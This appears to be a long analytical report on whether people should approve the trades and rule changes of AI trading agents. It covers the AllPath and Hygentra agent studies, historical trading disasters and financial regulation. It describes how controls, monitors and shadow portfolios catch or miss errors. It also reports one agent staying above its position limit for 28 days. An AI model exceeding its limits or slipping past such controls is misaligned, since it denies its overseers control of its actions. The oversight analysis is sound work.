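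Both vetoes concerned chip stocks. TSMC and Nvidia had risen too far to meet rules that waited for a dip before buying, so the agent proposed buying more near the current price. Zhang believed the industry was cyclical and prices would come back down. The proposals were consistent and broke no rule, so a coded check had no basis for rejecting them. Zhang and Li do not report whether the purchases would have made money, so the vetoes could have blocked either losing or winning trades.

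The sample is also too small to estimate precisely how often a reviewer would object. With two vetoes out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 4% to 78%.

Approval took between 11 minutes and 80.7 hours, with the longest wait spanning a weekend. Waiting until morning may cost nothing for changes the agent proposes after the market closes, but delay matters more for individual orders. The agent noted that waits of 20 to 120 minutes had led to trades on the wrong side of their trigger prices. For example, a rule to sell Micron above $1,050 produced a sale at $1,038, about 1.1% lower. Because waiting sometimes improves the price, a couple of examples are not enough to estimate the average cost of delay.

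### What happened after approval ended

The second policy removed the earlier approval requirement, but Zhang could still change the rules by chatting with the agent, and those changes needed approval. Zhang therefore moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

Of the 56 automatic changes, 32 were to the paper account and 24 were to a second account that only recorded Zhang's real holdings. They affected 20 strategies and added 19 rules. Zhang later removed 11 of those rules, after a median of eight days, and the agent removed another two. Four changes moved stop-losses, which sell a position once its price falls to a set level, closer to the market price, and five moved them further away.

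The removal of 11 out of 19 rules may make the agent's record look worse than it was, because the removals were not 11 separate judgements. On 31 August the agent added the same kind of exit rule for options to four strategies, and on 8 September Zhang removed all four. Zhang may also have removed some rules as part of a wider reorganisation. On the other hand, there were only a few days in which to remove any rule the agent added in late September, so the final share might have been higher with more time.

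If all 11 rules were mistakes, the agent traded under each one for about a week before anyone corrected it. Prior approval might have prevented that, but the evidence doesn't show that Zhang would have rejected the rules in advance. They might have looked sensible when proposed and become annoying only after a week of use.

### What the code caught and what only the person caught

Before applying a change to the strategy file, AllPath's code checked that the file was identical to the one the agent had read, that the version number increased, and that the change affected only the thesis and rules. Other limits capped the size of each order and the number of trades per day.

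The checks on rule changes rejected nothing, but they replaced three outdated drafts that someone could otherwise have approved by mistake, and they prevented the agent from giving itself more authority. Elsewhere, code caught an invalid closing price in a data feed and sent an unreadable analysis to a person instead of acting on it. The system was also set to require approval again if the account's value fell far enough, but no such fall occurred, so that safeguard remains untested.

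The person found problems that the code had not flagged as errors. At one point, all four live strategies had the status "draft", so the software was not monitoring them. Their stop-losses were inactive for days while every screen looked normal. Another time, the system displayed an order's submission time as the time of the trade, which misled Zhang for 17 hours.

A third problem arose while changes were applying automatically. The broker's system returned a success message without an order number, and AllPath recorded the orders as submitted. This used up five one-time rules on trades that never happened. Zhang discovered the problem by reading the journal.

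Zhang found these three problems by looking at what the system was doing. Requiring approval for proposals would not have caught them, because none of them involved a bad proposal. This part of the AllPath evidence supports having a person monitor the agent more than having a person approve its changes. It also suggests that the value of monitoring depends heavily on what the screen shows. After the "draft" incident, the system began showing a permanent warning on any strategy it was not monitoring.

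Zhang and Li say they cannot show that either policy is safer. The one person who judged the proposals had no money at stake and helped write the paper. The two periods came one after the other, in different markets. They report no returns, because seven and a half weeks would be too short to judge them. AllPath therefore shows what kinds of error a reviewer can catch, but not whether review raises returns.

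### When the control system is switched off

Naja and colleagues describe a second deployed case with some data on human intervention. They work for Hygentra, a company that sells AI trading tools, and studied four of its agents from 12 February to 27 August 2026. People designed each agent's strategy and limits. A language model chose what to trade and set the exit prices, and software executed the trades without a person approving each one. Of the 2,627 completed trades, 18% used real orders and the rest were simulated.

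The agents mostly stayed within their risk limits. About 97.5% of their losses, measured by the size of each loss relative to the trade's entry price, fell within the stop-loss the agent set when it opened the trade. Even so, one agent lost 0.043% per trade on average, and would still have lost 0.023% if every stop-loss had worked perfectly.

The main human intervention was a configuration change during a move to new infrastructure. It disabled the stop-losses and profit targets from 13 to 25 August, a period that included a sharp rally. Other processes closed 30 trades during that time. One agent's returns add up to a gain of 9.9 percentage points across all its trades but a loss of 4.7 points without those 30, so turning off the exits had, by luck, made the agent look profitable.

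Another control failed less noticeably. Each agent was supposed to hold at most five positions, but one held as many as seven and stayed above the limit for 28 days. That agent also had the best average return, so someone who checked only the returns would have had no reason to investigate.

The Hygentra record helps explain why a firm should log technical changes as well as vetoes. But none of its agents ran with human approval for each trade, so the record cannot be used to compare approval with autonomy. About 89% of the trades also have no recorded position size, so it is impossible to calculate an account's Sharpe ratio.

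### The missing trial

To show whether human approval raises returns, a trial would need to run the same agent with and without approval, in the same market and with the same capital, and assign the two policies at random.

A firm could start by freezing the agent's model and instructions and giving two accounts $1 million each. The agent would use only market data and make each proposal once, because a language model can answer the same question differently a second time. Software would send each proposal to both accounts. The order would go straight to the market in one account and wait for a person to approve or veto it in the other.

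Each Monday a coin toss would decide which account's trades needed a reviewer's approval that week, so that a difference between brokers would not be mistaken for an effect of approval. All trades would close by Friday, and the firm would then restore the accounts to equal size. The reviewer would not see the results of the account that didn't need approval. Both accounts would have the same coded limits, and a large enough loss in either would stop trading in both.

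This design separates the effect of waiting for approval from the effect of vetoes. Approved trades appear in both accounts, so the difference in their results between the two measures the cost of waiting. Vetoed trades appear in only one account, and their results there show the losses avoided or profits missed by vetoing them.

Using the same proposals in both accounts also makes the trial much shorter. Take the earlier example of a person who vetoes 22% of losing trades and 18% of winning ones, and ignore delay. If each proposal went to only one account, the firm would need about 196,000 proposals for an 80% chance of a significant result. If every proposal goes to both, it needs about 10,850. (The earlier figure of 3,100 was for showing that the vetoes were better than random ones, which is easier because random vetoes lose money.)

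Collecting 10,850 proposals would take about ten months at 50 a day, or 130 years at AllPath's pace of 12 reviewed orders in seven and a half weeks. The number needed would probably be higher, because trades on the same day tend to win or lose together.

Changes to an agent's rules need a different design, since one approved change can affect every later proposal. The firm could start 40 identical copies of the agent and randomly choose 20 whose changes require approval. If chance alone made the copies' annual returns vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a one-year trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.4-point difference between the two groups. Detecting smaller differences would require more copies or more years. At the rate of AllPath's paper account, the 20 copies would produce about 130 proposed changes a week. That is enough work for several reviewers, and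 the trial needs several anyway, because with only one it would mostly measure that person's judgement.

Neither design would turn up many rare errors, which may be the ones most worth catching. The firm could plant some, such as a price with a misplaced decimal point, and have software remove them before they reach the market. One planted error per 200 proposals would give 54 over the two-account trial. If the reviewers caught 40, the firm could estimate their catch rate at 74%, give or take about 12 percentage points.

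The firm should use real money, link the reviewers' pay to the results, and choose the main measure before the trial begins. The Sharpe ratio is a reasonable choice, but the firm should also report average return and drawdown. A reviewer who mostly vetoes risky trades could improve the Sharpe ratio while lowering the return.

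## Large losses and control failures

Large errors are too rare to study in a trial of practical length, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from regulators' orders and news reports on firms that lost heavily. In the best-documented cases, having a person approve each trade would seldom have prevented the loss. Checks on software changes, automatic limits and less borrowing would probably have helped more.

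### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker rather than a fund, failed because of a fault in SMARS, its software for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges. Forecasting played no part. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives a detailed account. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

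In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS. The code reused an on/off flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, so on that server the flag still switched on Power Peg. The function had originally counted the shares it traded to determine when to stop, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

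When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders Knight had already filled. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions, and lost more than $460 million.

Staff had a chance to catch the error before trading began. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that temporarily held unmatched trades. But their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic warnings and lagged when trading was heavy.

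Technicians then looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

A person approving the 212 customer orders would have had no reason to reject them, because they were genuine. Nobody could have approved the smaller orders one by one, since they produced about 1,500 trades a second. Requiring a reason for each trade would not have helped either. But the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. With that check, a person would have approved the change to the system, which takes minutes and is needed only once.

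An automatic limit could have contained the damage even if nobody had noticed the missed server. The account where the positions built up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Even a limit of $200 million, if connected, would have stopped trading after about 80 seconds, assuming the positions grew steadily to their final total of $6.65 billion. Knight would have lost about $14 million by then if the loss grew in proportion to the positions, and staff could have looked for the fault without losing more money every minute.

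Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the later trading loss.

### August 2007

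In August 2007, many quantitative funds lost money at the same time, even though their software was working as intended. These funds bought some US shares and bet against others, so that movements in the whole market would roughly cancel out. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes how the funds lost heavily on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, while the stock market moved relatively little. Most lost more on Thursday, but much of the movement in share prices reversed on Friday. The press later reported that some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds had lost 5–30% that month.

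Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy in the same style. Each day it bets against shares that beat the average the day before and buys those that trailed it, with the size of each bet proportional to the gap. The simulated strategy also lost money that week.

Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps because of a margin call, which is a lender's demand for more cash or collateral. Its sales would have pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and closing its bets against other shares would have pushed those prices up. Other funds then cut their positions, which made the losses worse. Khandani and Lo stress that this explanation is tentative and based on indirect evidence. In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) traced the selling back to July.

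Managers had to choose between cutting positions and trusting their models. According to Khandani and Lo, many of those who cut added to their losses and then missed part of Friday's rebound. Cutting may still have been a reasonable decision at the time.

| What happens next | Fund keeps its positions | Fund halves them after the second day |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10% on the fourth day | −5.7% | −7.6% |
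| Two more days of 5% losses | −22.6% | −16.4% |

If the manager wants the highest average return and these are the only two possibilities, it makes sense to cut unless the chance of a rebound is above about 77%. Past returns were little help in estimating that chance. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", and a risk model that treats such losses as practically impossible can't predict what happens after them.

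Knowing why the strategy worked might have helped more. A manager could have checked whether the companies' prospects had changed. If they had not, and shares popular with quantitative funds were all falling together, forced selling was a plausible explanation and a rebound was more likely. But a fund that had borrowed heavily might have had to sell even if its manager knew this. Approving the trades individually would have helped little, because each one was probably reasonable and the danger came from other funds making the same trades.

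Accounts differ on whether Renaissance trusted its models that week. Insiders told Bloomberg, in an article republished as Fin24's *Meet the scientists who makes the worlds most money* (2016), that the Medallion fund lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, within days. Executives were about to cut positions when the market rebounded. The article draws the lesson "Don't mess with the models." But according to Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019), which summarises a biography of Simons, he decided to sell more of the firm's shares until the market stabilised, and the decision met with scepticism.

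Both accounts could be true if the sales were small or mainly affected another Renaissance fund. Bloomberg reported in 2007 that Medallion still returned 3.9% for August. If the fund's entire fall of about a fifth happened that month, it must have gained about 30% from its low. Halving every position at the low would have left it down about 8% for the month.

The week therefore illustrates how much a badly timed override can cost. It is a poor example of faith in models, because even in the more flattering account, the executives were about to intervene when the rebound came.

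### Two Sigma's unlocked models

At the hedge fund manager Two Sigma, the risk came from people who could change the models. The SEC (2025) found that employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but that the firm failed to address them reasonably. Without admitting or denying the charges, Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. It also repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. The firm told InvestmentNews that it had reported the issue itself in 2023 and had since improved its procedures and oversight (*NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*).

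*Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, summarises the indictment of Wu, a former Two Sigma modeller. Prosecutors allege that Wu made unauthorised changes to the parameters of Two Sigma's models, then made more changes to hide the first ones after Two Sigma uncovered the scheme. Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024. The charges are wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, which are accusations and not findings of guilt.

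The copper rule shows why this kind of tampering is hard to spot. Anyone who secretly changed the typical three-month price move in its formula from 10% to 5% would double the signal and the position size. The fund's risk limits would trim the largest positions, but smaller ones could reach the market at twice their intended size. Each order would look like the model's own choice to the person approving it. The reason for the trade would still be valid, since copper prices would be just as likely to trend as before.

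Approval would have helped if it had applied to changes in the models. The software could have recorded who requested each new parameter and blocked it until a second person approved it. A committee's careful review of a model's code before launch offers little protection if one employee can change its parameters afterward.

A shadow portfolio could also work as an alarm. The firm would keep a locked copy of the approved model, give it the same data as the live one and compare the orders they proposed. Unlike a test of whether overrides make money, this comparison would not take years, because luck plays no part in it. Two identical models should propose identical orders, so any difference on the first day would mean an error or an unauthorised change. (A model that learns from its own trades would need a more complicated comparison.)

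Oversight works only if someone acts on warnings. Two Sigma's employees had spotted the vulnerabilities years before the firm reported them. The SEC also charged the firm with violating a rule that protects whistleblowers, which matters because staff who find a weakness need to be able to report it.

### July 2026

Shares linked to AI fell sharply in July 2026, hurting funds run by people and funds run by models. Situational Awareness, the hedge fund of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had the biggest loss. Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Take Big Hit in July After Bruising AI Selloff* reported that the fund lost 67% that month and sold most of its listed shares to Citadel at a 10% discount to meet margin calls. CNBC's *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reported that its assets fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion. A 67% loss would have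 left about $15 billion, so the two reports may be measuring different things.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in a widely read 165-page essay that more powerful AI was coming, and he built the fund around the idea that it would need far more chips, data centres and electricity. CNBC's Faber (2026) reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that the fund had also bet against software companies such as Adobe. Their shares rose sharply while chip shares fell, so both sides of the portfolio lost money at once.

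A fund with a reason to buy chip shares still has to decide how much to borrow. Son reported leverage of up to 400%, which may mean positions worth four times the investors' money. At that level, a fund holds $400 of shares for every $100 of its investors' money. If the shares fall by 10%, it has $360 of shares and $60 of investors' money, so its leverage has risen from four to six. To bring it back to four, the fund has to sell $120 of shares, a third of what it holds, while prices are falling.

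Aschenbrenner described something similar in a letter to investors, quoted in Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*. The fund tried to stay within its risk limits, but falling prices and a lack of buyers made this increasingly hard, and the situation became "essentially similar to a bank run". Aschenbrenner took full responsibility and promised a stronger risk team. Requiring approval from people who already believed in these trades would have changed little, but a risk manager who could cap borrowing regardless of the founder's views on AI might have saved much of the money.

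Jupiter Research Capital, a quantitative manager in Hong Kong, had a similar month on a much smaller scale. Its Jupiter Tactical Trading Fund managed about $186 million at the start of the year and gained around 60% in the first five months. By July 24, it had lost about 43% for the month, according to a Bloomberg report that cash.ch published as *Asiatischer Hedgefonds bricht wegen KI-Problematik um mehr als 40 Prozent ein*. The fund was meant to be market-neutral, so its bets for and against shares should have protected it from market-wide moves.

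Jupiter used leverage of two to four times. At four times, a fall of about 11% in its positions would have been enough to cost investors 43%. At two times, the positions would have had to fall by about 22%. Minghong, a much larger Chinese firm linked to Jupiter, also ran a market-neutral strategy, which was still up 4% for the year by 24 July. Quantitative managers typically don't use leverage for this kind of product in mainland China. This suggests that borrowing did more damage than the models, although the two firms may have used different ones. Outsiders don't know what Jupiter held or whether anyone there overrode the model, so they can't tell from this case whether human approval would have helped.

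Some larger Chinese quantitative funds also fell quickly. The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder’s fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026) reported that a fund at High-Flyer, the investment firm of DeepSeek's founder, lost 15.7% in the week to 17 July. Most of that loss came from the market, since the index the fund tries to beat fell by more than 12%. HanTak, a Beijing firm whose similar fund lost about 16%, told investors that signals that usually offset one another had all lost money at the same time. A person who judged each signal separately could easily have missed that risk.

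Shanghai-based Mingshi told investors that it had not overridden its model during the July sell-off, when the model bought more of the technology shares it already favoured. The strategy gained 16.6% in the first week of August, and Mingshi presented this as proof that models should decide without human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *China’s quant funds snap back in sign of resilience after rout*.

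One good week is weak evidence that managers should never override a model, especially when it comes from the fund that ranked first among 65 tracked by a Chinese broker. Quantitative funds that only bought shares had lost an average of 16% in July, and recovering from that takes a gain of 19%. Less than 8% of them had fully recovered by 7 August, compared with 13.5% of all Chinese hedge funds. Technology shares then fell again, and October's losses wiped out Chinese quantitative funds' gains for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026). A manager who adopted the rule in August would have gone into those losses still following it.

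Quantitative funds elsewhere often did well in July. 鲍 reported in *Millennium管理基金7月亏损2.1%，AI股震荡重创对冲基金* that Quantedge, which trades many kinds of asset systematically, gained 7.8%. News Anyway reported smaller gains at Two Sigma and Capital Fund Management. July's results therefore provide little evidence about whether people or models are better at avoiding large losses.

Quantitative funds had a difficult summer in 2025. Their losses mounted again in early July 2026, when a headline by 鲍 called the drawdown their worst since August 2025. A drawdown figure doesn't measure how managers responded. A fund that loses 8% and then sells everything can report the same drawdown as one that loses 8% and holds until prices recover. The 2025 losses are not enough to determine which response was better without a record of managers' overrides.

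### Comparing the cases

| Case | Type of fault | Speed | What people did | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code left on one server | 45 minutes | Missed the server, overlooked emails and made the fault worse | A second check of the installation; an automatic limit on positions |
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Many funds held similar positions | Four days | Many cut positions before the rebound | Less borrowing; knowing how many others held the same shares |
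| Two Sigma, 2019–2023 | Weak controls on who could change models | Years | Recognised the weakness but left it in place; one allegedly used it | Approval of every model change; comparison with a locked copy |
| Situational Awareness, July 2026 | Borrowing to make concentrated bets | Weeks | Chose the trades, then had to sell | An independent cap on borrowing |
| Jupiter, July 2026 | Losses magnified by borrowing | Just over three weeks | Unknown | Probably less borrowing |
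| Mingshi, July 2026 | Heavy exposure to technology shares | Weeks | Left the model alone | Perhaps a limit on exposure to one industry |
| Quantitative funds, summer 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

When losses build up over days or weeks, people have more time to think about a trade, but lenders can force a fund that has borrowed money to sell. By the end of July, Aschenbrenner could have had to sell chip shares even if he still believed they would recover. The ability to choose whether to override a model is most useful to a fund whose lenders cannot force it to sell.

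### Losses and profits that leave no trace

Investigators write case reports by working back from a disaster to its causes, which makes some precautions look more decisive than they were. Knight had no second technician check its installation, which now seems an obvious mistake. Other firms may have skipped the same check for years without trouble, but the SEC has no reason to write orders about them.

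Counts of failures can also mislead. Suppose 500 firms require human approval and 100 do not, and ten firms in each group suffer a large loss. The news will report the same number of large losses in each group, even though the failure rate is 2% with approval and 10% without it. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how much they borrow, so even the rates would not show that approval caused the difference.

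Successful oversight is hard to see in a fund's results. If a reviewer notices a misplaced decimal point and blocks the order, the fund's returns don't show the loss it avoided, and the reviewer may not know how large that loss would have been. If an automatic limit would have stopped the order a second later, the reviewer prevented almost no loss.

The cost of oversight is just as hard to see. Suppose those 500 firms manage $1 billion each, and that delays and vetoes of good trades cost each of them 0.5% a year. Together they would lose $2.5 billion a year, more than five times what Knight lost, but no single firm would lose enough to make the news. To be worth that cost, approval would have to prevent at least six losses the size of Knight's every year. Nobody can count the prevented losses or the missed profits from newspaper reports.

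Stories about models that recovered have a similar bias. Medallion and Mingshi both had good results to report after a crisis, but a fund that trusted its model until it had to close has no later returns to report, and its former managers have little reason to publicise the decision.

Firms could recover some of the missing evidence by adding near misses to their override logs, including orders that an automatic limit stopped. They would also need to record whether another control would have caught each order. They could then use a shadow portfolio to estimate roughly what each one would have made or lost.

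## Who answers for a trade that no person chose

When a fund loses money on a trade that no person chose, the firm still has to answer for it. Regulators and courts have so far treated a trading model as a tool of the firm that uses it. It is much less clear which person inside the firm is responsible. The rules make people answerable for testing the model, limiting it and being able to stop it, but rarely require anyone to explain a particular trade.

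### Limits, approvals and the kill switch

The main US rule on automated share orders applies to brokers rather than funds. Under the market-access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker that trades on an exchange, or lets customers trade through it, must set credit or capital limits in advance. Its systems must reject orders that would exceed those limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC penalised Knight Capital under this rule.

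An order for $3 million of shares in a copper miner passes or fails these checks the same way whether an analyst or a neural network chose it. But people at brokers who design or significantly modify trading algorithms have to register, according to *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers.

Fund managers have a broader obligation. US investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, an adviser must investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. For a model, that plausibly means checking the data, the code and the tests. The interpretation does not require a separate economic reason for each position.

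The SEC has acted against quantitative managers that hid or ignored faults. In 2011 AXA Rosenberg paid a $25 million penalty and $217 million to clients after concealing an error in its model's code. The SEC also acted against Two Sigma for leaving known weaknesses unfixed.

European rules cover more of a firm's internal operations. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. A technical standard called RTS 6 supplies the details. The UK has kept its own version, which opens with *General organisational requirements* and covers an algorithm from its first test to its shutdown.

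Before launch, the firm must test the algorithm away from the live market and set limits on its orders and positions. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the algorithm and any substantial update to it. For each material change, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

Once the algorithm is live, RTS 6 requires the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor it in real time. Software must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. It must also disable a strategy that has repeated a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may still send a blocked order if risk management checks it and a designated person authorises it. This is the closest RTS 6 comes to requiring human approval of a trade.

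The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders doesn't sell what the fund already owns. If software has bought $2 million of a $3 million copper order when someone presses the button, the fund still has $2 million of copper. A person then has to decide whether to keep it, which is hard without knowing why the model placed the order.

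A firm cannot avoid these rules by having a trader approve every order. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, said in a February supervisory briefing that a trade is algorithmic if software sets the order's timing, price or quantity, even if a person authorises it. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either. So a manager who gets 20 stock names from a neural network and works out the orders by hand may fall outside the rules.

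Many funds may also escape the rules because, as the law firm CMS notes in its commentary *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms that manage investors' money often have no direct connection to an exchange. ESMA says that when one firm generates orders and another executes them, the executing firm must comply, though CMS finds it unclear how this would work. A hedge fund could therefore run an opaque model while the bank that executes its orders answers for the controls on them.

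### How much the staff have to understand

RTS 6 also requires a firm to employ enough people with technical knowledge of its algorithms and strategies. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and both they and risk staff need enough authority to challenge the traders. ESMA concludes from these requirements that trading algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

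Aspect's rationale requirement is much stricter than ESMA's guidance. A firm could probably satisfy ESMA by explaining that a network uses 300 inputs, learns from ten years of prices and can never put more than 3% of the fund into one metal. Nobody would have to know why any of those inputs should predict the price of copper. ESMA's briefing is also non-binding, although national regulators may use it when they inspect firms.

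ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests a model only when an update changes its typical position size by more than 5%, and each monthly retraining raises that size by 2%. No single update triggers a test, but after two years the positions are 61% larger. If the firm instead compared each version with the last one it had tested, the third update would trigger a test.

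The EU's AI Act explicitly requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and must stay alert to automation bias. CMS lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance among the high-risk uses in finance. Trading is not one of them, so the oversight requirement does not apply to a fund's trading model. That could change, since the list is reviewed every year.

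In its briefing, ESMA applies existing trading rules to AI rather than creating a separate regime for agents. In the US, FINRA's 2026 oversight report cautioned brokers about agents that act without human approval and whose steps are hard to trace afterwards. Neither regulator has required a person to approve each trade an agent makes.

### The senior manager's share of the blame

The UK comes closest to deciding who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can penalise the manager only if it shows that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A large loss by a trading model does not prove this on its own, and a manager who insisted on good tests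 and sensible limits may have done everything the regime requires.

What counts as reasonable steps is less certain when the model is opaque. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on what it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money apply RTS 6. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and most had formal procedures for launching an algorithm. Human oversight was weaker. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, and some lists of algorithms did not specify who could operate them. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms had a poor understanding of how the suppliers had developed them. The FCA later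 disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations (formal assurances from a firm) with two of the ten.

The FCA's examples of good practice included firms where a senior manager had to approve every change to an algorithm, however small. That may work for a firm with a few stable programs. But if a firm retrains 50 models every week, the manager would have to approve about ten changes every working day. The manager could still meet the requirement by approving changes unread.

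### A reasonable basis for a system

Investment professionals also have their own code. Members of the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, must have "a reasonable and adequate basis" for any investment action, supported by appropriate research. Under the institute's guidance on quantitative models, members don't have to master every technical detail, but they must understand a model's assumptions and limitations. The code is not law, but a member who breaks it can lose the institute's professional title.

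*When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece on the CFA Institute's blog, applies this standard to a portfolio that trades at 3:07 a.m. while everyone is asleep. It argues that the real decision is the design of the system, including its limits and when it must alert a person, and that the reasonable basis must therefore support the design rather than each trade. Its test case is a portfolio that gradually becomes too concentrated although no trade breaks a limit.

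Suppose a fund allows no holding to exceed 5% of its assets. Over ten weeks, its agent puts 3% into each of ten holdings, including copper, several mining companies and a maker of excavators. Each has a volatility of 30% a year. If their returns were uncorrelated, the ten together would give the fund a volatility of about 2.8%. But all ten depend on Chinese construction, and if every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 8.1%.

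Requiring a reason for each trade would not have prevented this. A person who saw one purchase a week, each with a sound explanation, could sensibly have approved all ten. The correlation could also have risen after the last purchase, and the risk would then have nearly tripled with no trade to approve. The fault was in limiting each holding without limiting what the holdings had in common. This case therefore supports the blog's argument that the design needs its own justification.

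Not all of the article's remedies would have worked here, though. It suggests that investment committees ask how often an agent operates near its limits. This agent never went above 3%, and its limit was 5%, so the answer would have reassured the committee every month. Someone would have had to ask a different question, such as how much the fund would lose if Chinese construction collapsed.

Holding anyone responsible under this approach is also harder than the article implies. The article describes accountability as "distributed across design, approval, and oversight", which could give everyone an excuse. The designer could say they built what the committee approved, the committee could say it relied on the risk team's tests, and the risk team could say it saw no breach. A firm could avoid some of this by making one person responsible for the portfolio's total exposure to any common cause,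 whichever model did the buying.

Requiring a reasonable basis for the system instead of for each trade doesn't settle the dispute between Lueck and Asness either. Good results on fresh data, strict limits and a working kill function might be a reasonable basis for using a signal that nobody can explain. The institute's guidance calls for some understanding, but a researcher can know how a signal behaves and when it tends to fail without knowing why it makes money.

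The article's main concern is what happens after approval. Staff may widen a limit to reduce overrides and never tighten it again, or let an agent do new jobs because it seems to work. The system then gains freedom without anyone deciding to grant it, so no one has to justify it.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The Singapore case *B2C2 v Quoine* shows how a court can look for human knowledge behind an automated trade. B2C2 traded on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran. Whenever the exchange had almost no other orders, B2C2's program offered to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine emptied the list of orders, when that price was roughly 250 times the market price. The exchange's software then automatically closed some customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2, whose price was the best available. Quoine reversed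 the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew or should have known about it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. But B2C2's staff learned of the trades only after they had happened.

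The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. It asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and had set out to exploit such mistakes. It found that B2C2's programmer had not. It also found that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

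Four of the court's five judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented and thought any reasonable trader who saw such prices would have recognised a serious error.

Quoine wanted the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority refused because both sides had chosen to trade through programs without keeping a right to review the results. A firm that gives up human approval of its trades may therefore be unable to rely in court on the argument that a person would have rejected a trade that went wrong.

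The majority also counted anything that the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the contract was formed. That matters to a firm with a human on the loop. Suppose an employee notices that a rival's faulty program is selling copper at a tenth of its usual price, and leaves the fund's model running to buy more. Any trades after that could be open to challenge, even though the employee didn't choose them.

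If nobody had been watching, the fund would have had no such knowledge. But funds still have reason to watch the screen, because RTS 6 requires real-time monitoring and the Singapore court treats wilful blindness as knowledge.

The ruling covers deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. After the original trial, Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) noted that a court might rule differently on a system that acts independently of its programmers. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines that problem for systems that run without a human in the loop.

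Determinism may be the wrong test for deciding whose knowledge matters. A neural network with fixed weights is deterministic in the court's sense, yet its programmer may have no idea what price it will offer tomorrow. A language-model agent can give different answers to the same question, but the person who launched it may have seen it make the same kind of offer in a hundred tests. That person's knowledge could be more relevant than the programmer's.

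### What the client was told

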